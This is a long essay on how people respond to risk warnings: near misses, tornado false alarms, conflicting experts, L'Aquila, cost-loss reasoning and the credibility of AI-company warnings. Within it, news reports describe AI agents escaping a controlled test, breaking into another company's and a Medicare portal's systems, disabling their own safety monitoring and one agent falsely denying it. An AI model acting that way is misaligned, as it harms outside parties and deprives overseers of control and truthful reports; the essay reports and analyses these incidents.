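A near miss does not always reassure people. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes a "resilient" reading, in which people conclude that they can withstand the hazard, from a "vulnerable" one, in which they conclude that it nearly harmed them. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, tested the difference by telling people about an earlier hurricane. People who heard about a near miss with no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing or people who heard about a near miss in which the harm was obvious. A harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, but no more willing to take risks.

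People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that measures people's general tendency to see near misses as signs of resilience or vulnerability. Their scores predicted how they responded to an imaginary disaster. Dillon says researchers still need to learn which interpretation prevails when people with different experiences of near misses decide together, as company managers or cabinet members would.

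Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida in 2019 but stayed offshore, which let researchers study a real near miss. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone areas while the storm approached, and 255 of them again several months later. Their average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Their concern about the consequences of a flood and their estimates of its probability and cost did not change significantly.

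This result is much weaker than the experiments would lead us to expect. Even the small drop in worry might have occurred because the storm had gone, since people tend to worry more when a hurricane is heading for them. De Wolf and colleagues had no comparison group to separate relief from false confidence. The experiments show that a near miss can make people less careful, but we don't know how large or lasting the effect is outside experiments.

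### False alarms in tornado country

People who evacuate for a storm that turns away may feel that the warning was wrong. In 1996, many people in South Carolina left home because of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast later that year. Dow and Cutter found, in a study described by Dillon, that the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

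Tornadoes are a harder test because about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings.

The strongest evidence that false alarms weaken the response to later warnings comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared tornadoes in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after they controlled for the strength of the tornado, how often tornadoes occurred there and how much notice people had. But they had no data on whether anyone had heard a warning or taken shelter.

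For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

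This makes the result hard to explain. If people stop sheltering because they are tired of false alarms, they should have noticed them. Some other feature of those counties might explain the difference, or people might learn to discount sirens without being able to say how often the alarms are false. The sample was also weak, since only 11% of the households responded and 31% of the respondents were over 65.

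Respondents disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. People who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, and perceptions of how often false alarms happened were linked about twice as strongly to trust as to the actual false-alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues think that trust probably makes people more forgiving of failed warnings, and that failed warnings probably also destroy trust.

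A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no cry-wolf effect. It surveyed about 4,100 people in 12 southeastern states, including around 1,000 in mobile homes. The number of warnings in a person's county and the share that were false did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. False alarms were very frequent almost everywhere, averaging nearly 88% of warnings, so any effect of having more or fewer of them may have been hard to detect.

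Together, these studies suggest that false alarms can reduce the response to warnings, but much less reliably than the fable implies. Unless forecasting improves, forecasters can issue fewer false alarms only by waiting for stronger evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how US forecasters did this and, as a result, missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that having fewer false alarms still had merit.

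A family loses perhaps half an hour in the basement to a false tornado warning. If a government shuts down AI systems that hospitals and banks depend on because of a false alarm, the losses could be enormous, and officials may be much less forgiving the next time. We can't infer from tornado research how many false alarms they would tolerate, especially if an opponent deliberately set off some of them to wear officials down.

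### The charge of crying wolf

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, a leading AI company, because he feared AI could threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade above 10%, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accuses people like Coxon of raising false alarms. He complains that Coxon gave no evidence and little detail about how the disaster would happen. He also lists failed predictions from the technology industry, including Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would be gone in two years. He thinks exaggerated warnings advertise how powerful the technology is and that the public no longer knows what to believe. He still considers the risk of rogue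 AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure serious, and says exaggeration distracts from it.

Jones is right that a warning should come with reasons. He also wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, but that claim was soon out of date. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

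The charge of crying wolf fits some of his examples better than others. Gates gave a date for the end of spam, and spam continued past it. Hubinger's forecast covers a decade that has barely begun, so it can't yet be a false alarm. A tornado warning covers a specific area and expires at a set time, so anyone can check it within the hour, and forecasters can add up the results of thousands of warnings.

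Hubinger's forecast would be hard to score even in 2036. Suppose someone starts out giving a 50% chance that he is right about a 10% risk and a 50% chance that there is no risk. If the decade passes safely, that person should still give a 47% chance that he was right, because a decade with a 10% risk usually passes safely. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, one safe year would lower that person's estimate only from 50% to 49.7%.

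This protects people who issue such warnings from being proved wrong, but it also keeps them from earning trust through a record of correct warnings. A weather forecaster can point to tornadoes that came after a warning. An AI researcher who wants a similar record would have to predict whether smaller events will happen within a few months, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system without its developer's permission.

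### What the incidents of 2026 taught

Anyone who made that prediction in early 2026 would have been right. OpenAI said that over the summer its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Reuters reported that neither company knew at first.

The break-in did real but limited harm to the other company. As a possible step towards something much worse, it looks like a near miss, and people can read it in either of the ways Dillon describes. They can see it as an event that nearly became much worse, because the agents got out of an environment meant to hold them and into the systems of a company that had never agreed to take part. Nobody noticed at first, so nobody could have stopped them if they had begun to do serious damage. People can also see the incident as contained, because the companies found out, OpenAI made it public, and no catastrophe followed.

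Dorian was easier to interpret. Forecasters published a map of the tracks the storm might take, which for a time covered almost all of Florida, so residents could see how a small change in direction would have brought the hurricane ashore. Nobody can map the possible outcomes for OpenAI's agents in this way. To call an event a near miss, we need some idea of how likely it was to end in disaster, and for most hazards we get that from records of past events. Without such records, a sceptic can say that the agents were never close to causing a catastrophe, and this is difficult to disprove.

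Other cases are just as ambiguous. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

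By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). That is too small a sample to show that such incidents are safe. If each one had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in severe harm, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be a 38% chance that none of the 19 did. But someone who follows the news could easily conclude from them that AI agents misbehave fairly often and that nothing terrible happens.

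Events so far do not seem to have reassured the public much. In a Reuters poll in September, most Americans said AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm. Officials and developers may be more easily reassured because they have to decide whether to pay for precautions, and Dillon's experiments show that expertise does not prevent this.

An article from AIHA, an association for occupational health and safety professionals, suggests asking whether good work or dumb luck prevented an accident in any near miss. For the agents that left OpenAI's test, the answer depends on why they went no further. If a safeguard stopped them, engineers can test whether it would also stop a more capable agent. If they had no reason to do anything worse, the next agents might have a reason to.

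## Warnings when experts disagree about the danger

Engineers who study why OpenAI's agents went no further may reach different conclusions, and an official who consults two of them may get opposite advice. In the PADM, the official then cannot get past the first question, whether the threat is real. People who get a vague warning can call others for the missing details, but people who get contradictory warnings must also decide whom to believe, and another call may only add a third opinion. Contradictory warnings also give anyone who dreads the consequences of acting a defensible reason to wait.

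A family on the Texas coast might hear one forecaster say that the storm surge will reach their street and another say that it will stop short. Residents near Three Mile Island faced a similar problem in 1979, when they heard conflicting statements about the accident there. But forecasts of a hurricane's track get more accurate as it approaches, so the family can expect the two forecasters to move closer to agreement within a day or so, whereas nobody can say when AI experts will.

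### Vague estimates, conflicting estimates and manufactured doubt

Suppose a town asks two hydrologists how likely its river is to flood this winter. They might agree on an imprecise answer, such as a chance between 5% and 20%. Or one might confidently say 5% and the other 20%, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

In another town, the hydrologists might agree that the risk is high, while a builder with riverside houses to sell pays a consultant to say the science is unsettled. Tobacco companies used this method for decades, and one of them wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product".

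The town should respond differently in each case, although a resident who half-listens to the news will hear every time that the experts aren't sure. If both hydrologists accept the same range, the town can plan around it. If they disagree, it needs to find out which of their assumptions differ. If the builder has paid to create the doubt, it should go by what the hydrologists say.

Asking each expert separately for a best estimate and a range helps to distinguish shared uncertainty, conflict between experts, and paid doubt. Experts who share an imprecise estimate will give similar wide ranges, while those who conflict may give narrow ranges that don't overlap. Someone paid to cast doubt may avoid giving a figure, since the client only needs people to think it is too early to act. But payment doesn't prove that someone is wrong. In the AI debate, each side questions the other's motives, and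 some sceptics call the warnings marketing.

### How people react to conflicting experts

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared reactions to two equally believable sources who contradicted each other with reactions to two who gave the same vague message, with equivalent information overall. People generally preferred the vague sources and found them more credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspect that a source is untrustworthy and forces them to disagree with at least one of the two.

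But when the outcome was bad, people's preferences were almost evenly split. When a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer conflicting sources, perhaps because one source offered some hope. They still rated the conflicting sources as less credible, and credibility matters more for a warning than which kind of uncertainty people prefer.

In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked 100 adults in the United States and Britain to imagine choices such as whether to buy a new medicine. In one version, two bloggers both said that the medicine helped 30% to 70% of patients. In the other, one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%. People who read the conflicting figures trusted the bloggers less and had a weaker preference for the medicine. In a later experiment, the effect on preference shrank when the researchers offset the loss of credibility. Officials may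 therefore reduce the effect of disagreement by explaining why competent and honest experts disagree.

These experiments may exaggerate the problem for real warnings. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025), people choosing between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one treated conflicting and vague odds alike. They strongly disliked conflicting odds only when they had to choose between a lottery with conflicting odds and an otherwise identical one with vague odds. Someone who hears AI experts disagree doesn't have a similar warning that is vague but unanimous to compare it with.

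Insurers are a useful test because their work includes pricing uncertain disasters. Cabantous (2007) found that 78 French actuaries charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more still when the uncertainty came from conflicting estimates (*Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*).

A follow-up with 80 insurers in the United States only partly confirmed this. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, told them that two modelling firms had estimated the yearly chance of severe damage to a house. Depending on the scenario, both firms said 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one said 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with when both firms said 1%, insurers charged on average 25% more for a one-year policy when the firms gave the same range and 30% more when they disagreed. The difference between 25% and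 30% was not statistically significant, and for house fires insurers charged less when the firms disagreed than when they gave the same range.

House fires were also the only hazard for which disagreement clearly damaged the firms' reputations. When the firms disagreed about fires, 44% of insurers thought at least one had done poor work, compared with 15% when they agreed. For floods and hurricanes, the difference was not significant. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they probably expected competent firms to agree. AI experts have less data than hurricane modellers, and people who know this may forgive them for disagreeing, but those who think the risk of an AI disaster can be measured like that of a house fire will be less forgiving.

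Insurers responded to uncertainty by being more cautious, but voters may do the opposite. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. The two findings are compatible if uncertainty pushes people towards whatever they regard as the safe default. An insurer can protect itself by raising the price, while a voter's default is to leave things as they are rather than pay for a new policy. Most governments considering a restriction on AI have the same default as voters, so disagreement among experts will probably delay them.

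### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months by March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was warning of a larger one based on radon gas measurements, a method most seismologists considered unreliable. He reportedly expected an earthquake in the nearby town of Sulmona, and when it did not come, officials reported him to the police for spreading alarm.

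On 31 March, Italy's civil protection department brought a group of leading scientists to L'Aquila to assess the risk. They considered a large earthquake unlikely in the short term but said they could not rule one out. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Seismologists reject that reasoning. De Bernardinis also agreed when the interviewer suggested that people relax with a glass of wine.

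A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Many families in L'Aquila customarily slept outdoors or in their cars after a strong tremor, and one had struck a few hours earlier. Bereaved relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two.

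The seismologists largely agreed that the risk was small and uncertain. But residents heard a public argument between Giuliani, who said an earthquake was coming, and an official who said it wasn't. Giuliani's claims were poorly founded, and the official had no better basis for ruling an earthquake out. An honest message would have been that the danger was higher than usual, that a large earthquake was still unlikely, and that anyone in a fragile old building might reasonably sleep elsewhere.

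Governments could make the same mistake with AI. If an employee of an AI company announces that everyone will be dead by 2030, a minister may be tempted to reply that there is nothing to worry about. That reply could be unjustified even if the announcement is wrong.

### How far apart AI experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their views from May and June 2026. One question concerned the probability of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The table gives the experts' median estimate, so half the experts gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

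| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts who agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be could still put the risk for 2050 at 1% and 5%, because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

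Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The public's figure was 35%, so experts are not always calmer about AI than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), however, found that 119 academic experts saw lower risks than the public across 71 imagined uses and effects of AI. Those scenarios covered subjects such as art, jobs and medical diagnosis as well as warfare.

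A median doesn't show how far individuals disagree. The best figures on this come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, when models were much weaker. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the answers of the 1,321 who gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Even without the most extreme tenth of answers, the range was 0% to 70%.

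Some individuals have since given estimates near the top of that range. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who shared all of Williams's views about the technology but expected governments to step in could give a much lower number.

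Experts can also appear to agree when they are talking about different things. A newspaper could report each of the following three estimates as a 10% risk of AI catastrophe. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for an existential catastrophe within a decade. The 10% in the table is for the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and on average gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but the study's definition of a catastrophe included $100 billion in financial losses, which a civilisation could survive.

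Many people now check a worrying claim by asking a chatbot, which makes apparent agreement more of a problem. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Someone who consulted two chatbots would probably get similar answers and might take the second as independent confirmation of the first. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls of experts, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist.

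### What they disagree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Their unfamiliarity might explain their lower concern, or they might have seen little reason to study a field whose premises they found implausible. Despite the split, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

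*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. It paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the points on which each pair differed. About 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% concerned predictions, 19% current facts and 11% values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result suggests that few of these disputes are between people who care about humanity's survival and people who don't.

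One pair is the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would give people time to respond. He argues that if someone uses AI to manipulate people, the targets' own AI assistants will be at least as clever and will block the attempt, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects no one to keep a decisive lead for long, because new techniques spread quickly through the industry. He points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

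Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is impossible in the long run. It would be like writing the most complex program ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century, while the program rewrote itself and hostile people interfered with it. Mathematical checks can make a failure less likely but can't rule it out. Companies recover from ordinary security failures and learn from them, but humanity couldn't recover from extinction and try again.

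LeCun's argument is strongest for harms that people can survive and correct, such as fraud. It is weaker if the first serious failure could be permanent, because people developed many past countermeasures only after something went wrong. Yampolskiy has a good case that nobody can guarantee AI will stay safe forever. But the same is true of nuclear weapons, and we can't infer from the lack of a guarantee whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 90%. The two disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

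Recent evidence bears more on speed than on recovery. The time horizons METR measures have grown quickly, which makes it harder to argue that there will be plenty of time to adapt. The break-in by OpenAI's agents can support either man's view, since it went unnoticed at first but did only limited harm.

Many sceptics of existential risk from AI still worry about lesser harms. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a briefing at which Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said there was no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk. He also said that AI was now capable and autonomous enough to cause real concern about cybersecurity and the lack of regulation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters doubted that a disaster would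 ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller ones to prompt protective laws first. Their low estimates depend on governments responding to warnings, so a government would be wrong to cite those estimates as a reason to ignore a warning.

More discussion may not bring experts together. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight didn't change their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to come, and nobody tested how an equally persuasive sceptic would have affected the estimates. But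 most officials know about as much as the newcomers, not the experts, so whom they hear first could greatly affect their view of the risk.

A track record might help governments decide whom to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differed roughly tenfold. As the questions about 2030 come due, the institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from others in their views on long-term risks. Until then, governments will have to decide without knowing which group is right.

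### When disagreement changes the decision

Meteorologists have a rule for deciding when an uncertain forecast justifies a precaution. Suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard overnight for $2,000, and a frost would destroy a crop worth $10,000. If the probability of frost is p, leaving the heaters off costs an average of p × $10,000, so heating is worthwhile when p is more than 2,000/10,000, or 20%. In general, if a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when p exceeds C/L. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 60%, the grower should turn on the heaters without waiting to find out who is right, because both forecasts are above 20%.

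Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of an AI disaster costing $100 billion at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The expected loss is $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. The table applies the rule to three precautions, each of which would prevent the disaster.

| Cost of the precaution | C/L | At a 10% risk | At a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.02% | Take it | Take it |
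| $2 billion | 2% | Take it | Don't take it |
| $20 billion | 20% | Don't take it | Don't take it |

The experts' estimates differ a hundredfold, but their disagreement affects the decision only for precautions that cost between $100 million and $10 billion, which here includes only the $2 billion one. An official who hears that experts are deeply divided should therefore ask what the proposed precaution costs before asking who is right.

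The official can decide on precautions in the disputed range without knowing which group is right. If the worried group has probability w of being right, the overall risk is w × 10% plus (1 − w) × 0.1%, which exceeds 2% when w is above about 19%. An official who thinks the sceptics are probably right, but gives the worried group a one in four chance, should still pay the $2 billion.

The rule also explains why two people can respond differently to the same risk. After the L'Aquila earthquake, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi combined earthquake probabilities with the costs and benefits of evacuation in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (2010). They found that evacuating a large area is rarely worth the cost and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings. But for a family in an old stone house, a night in the car is a very small inconvenience compared with what they could lose.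 Telling that family to relax could therefore have been a mistake even if the authorities were right not to evacuate the city.

Waiting for better evidence is another option, and its cost depends on whose estimate is right. If the worried group's 10% is spread evenly over ten years, a year's delay exposes the public to about a 1% chance of the disaster, or an average loss of $1 billion. By the sceptics' estimate, the average loss from the same delay is about $10 million. Waiting makes sense if a year of research is likely to settle the disagreement and the precaution will still be available afterwards.

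### Where the rule fails

The calculation so far assumes that the precaution works completely. If the $2 billion measure would prevent only a tenth of such disasters, the worried group's estimate makes it worth $1 billion on average, and even they should reject it. Experts who agree on the probability of a disaster can therefore disagree about what to do, because they may disagree about how well a precaution would work.

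The rule also requires a figure for the loss, and there is no agreed figure for human extinction. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. Applied to 8 billion people, that comes to about $100 quadrillion, so even a 0.1% risk would justify spending $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. But economists derive the $13 million from what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it was never meant for valuing extinction. Counting the future generations who would never be born makes the loss far larger. With a large enough loss, the rule justifies every precaution at any probability above zero, so it no longer helps anyone choose between them.

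Precautions can have risks of their own. A country that halts its most advanced AI projects might let a less careful rival take the lead, and might delay medical treatments that AI would have helped to develop. If the $20 million precaution carries a 0.5% chance of causing a separate $100 billion loss, its average cost rises to $520 million. That is still well worth paying if the risk of disaster is 10%, but far too much if it is 0.1%, so the two groups no longer agree on which option in the table is cheapest. They may also disagree about the 0.5%, since LeCun and Yampolskiy would probably have different views on what happens if a rival gets ahead.

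Finally, the fruit grower who pays for the heating also owns the crop. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to harm from AI, but that the developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for preventing it. If a developer could lose at most $10 billion of its own money in a $100 billion disaster, the $2 billion precaution is worth buying for the developer only if the risk is above 20%, but for the public as a whole if the risk is above 2%.

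## Warnings from the companies that create the risk

A developer that would bear only a tenth of the losses from a disaster has less reason than the public to prevent it, and may also hold the best evidence of how likely it is. When an AI company warns about its own technology, many people immediately ask what the company gains by doing so. A family on the Texas coast may doubt that a hurricane forecast is accurate, but they have little reason to ask what the forecaster gains, because the National Weather Service earns nothing from a storm and forecasters elsewhere can track the same storm with their own satellites.

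### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists usually divide a source's credibility into expertise, the ability to know the truth, and trustworthiness, the willingness to tell it. A hurricane forecaster has both. An engineer at a frontier AI developer has expertise few outsiders can match but may own shares in the company, while a university researcher with no shares may never have seen the company's strongest models.

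Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, tested how people allow for a speaker's motives. Students read a speech that took the environmental side in a dispute about a company polluting a river. What they had learned about the speaker or his audience led some to expect this position and others to expect the opposite. The speech was more persuasive to students who had expected the opposite. Students who could attribute his position to his background, or to a wish to please his audience, discounted the speech. Those who couldn't tended to conclude that the facts had convinced him.

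Eagly and colleagues distinguished knowledge bias, where a speaker's background keeps him from seeing the truth, from reporting bias, where he sees the truth but won't say it. People who call AI warnings a sales pitch are alleging reporting bias. Those who think AI researchers have read too much science fiction are alleging knowledge bias, and proving that the researchers are sincere would not rebut that claim.

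A disreputable source can be persuasive when he argues against his own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. By the same logic, a warning from a distrusted AI company could still persuade people if it clearly hurt the company, but it is hard to tell whether a warning does.

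### What a developer gains and loses by warning

A frontier developer has good reasons to play down danger. If it admits a model could cause a catastrophe, lawyers can quote the admission after an accident, legislators can use it to justify restrictions, and investors may decide the company is a bad risk.

AI companies may also have reasons to emphasise the danger. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that a technology able to end civilisation sounds worth an enormous investment, and that customers will assume it can handle routine tasks such as managing email. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings that could value each at around a trillion dollars. Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends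 it to, and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

A warning can also lead to rules that hurt competitors more than the company that asked for them. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports similar suspicion among the public. In a June survey of 1,690 US adults, 43% thought the industry's proposed regulations were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% saw both motives equally. The rest didn't know enough to judge.

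The companies' advertising is some evidence against the argument that their warnings are marketing. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they sold themes such as efficiency and empowerment. If warnings of extinction attracted customers, some advertiser would presumably have used them. A defender of the argument can answer that the commercials are for customers and the warnings are for investors, who care more about how powerful the technology may become.

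Some warnings also make poor advertising for any audience. A company can boast indirectly by saying that its product is dangerous, but it gains much less by saying that it doesn't know how to keep the product under control. It also isn't obvious that a company would attract business by asking for a law that could block its own products. In September, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for such a law, which would require testing of frontier models and include a power to block the most advanced ones if they prove unsafe.

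Even if the marketing argument is correct, it shows only that a company's warning is weak evidence of danger, not that the danger is small. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would announce a danger 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. After the announcement, the official should raise the estimate to about 13%. If the company were equally likely to warn in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if the company is more likely to warn about safe models than about dangerous ones, which hardly anyone claims.

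### Twelve days in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

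Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

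Evan Hubinger, who still heads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) News reports focused on his estimate of the risk, more than 10% within a decade. But he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best and did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei referred to the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents and said it could have been far worse. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed the same day. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower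 pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

President Trump called the warnings a hoax. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. In a national survey that Reuters and the polling company Ipsos finished on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The warnings had reached most of the country within days, whereas many disaster warnings fail because people never hear them.

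Messages are usually more persuasive when several sources agree, but four rival companies with the same commercial interests are not independent sources. If one company's warning might be a bid for investment or favourable regulation, the other three companies' warnings might be too. Coxon and Hubinger add something different because their statements could harm their own interests.

### How much a costly statement proves

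Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is something most people wouldn't do unless they meant it, because they would lose too much by doing it. A mayor who tells everyone to leave town is more convincing if he closes his own shop and leaves too.

Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Researchers who had resigned from other companies over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years, and their shares had presumably vested already. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, so he retains some financial interest in AI.

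An example with invented numbers shows how much personal sacrifice can add to a warning's credibility. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a particular researcher believes the danger is grave. If 40% of researchers who believe this would say so in a post, as would 20% of those who don't, a post should raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to 67%. If 2% of believers would resign and give up their shares, compared with 0.1% of the others, a resignation should raise it from 50% to 95%. An act that very few people take can therefore be much better evidence of sincerity than one that many people take.

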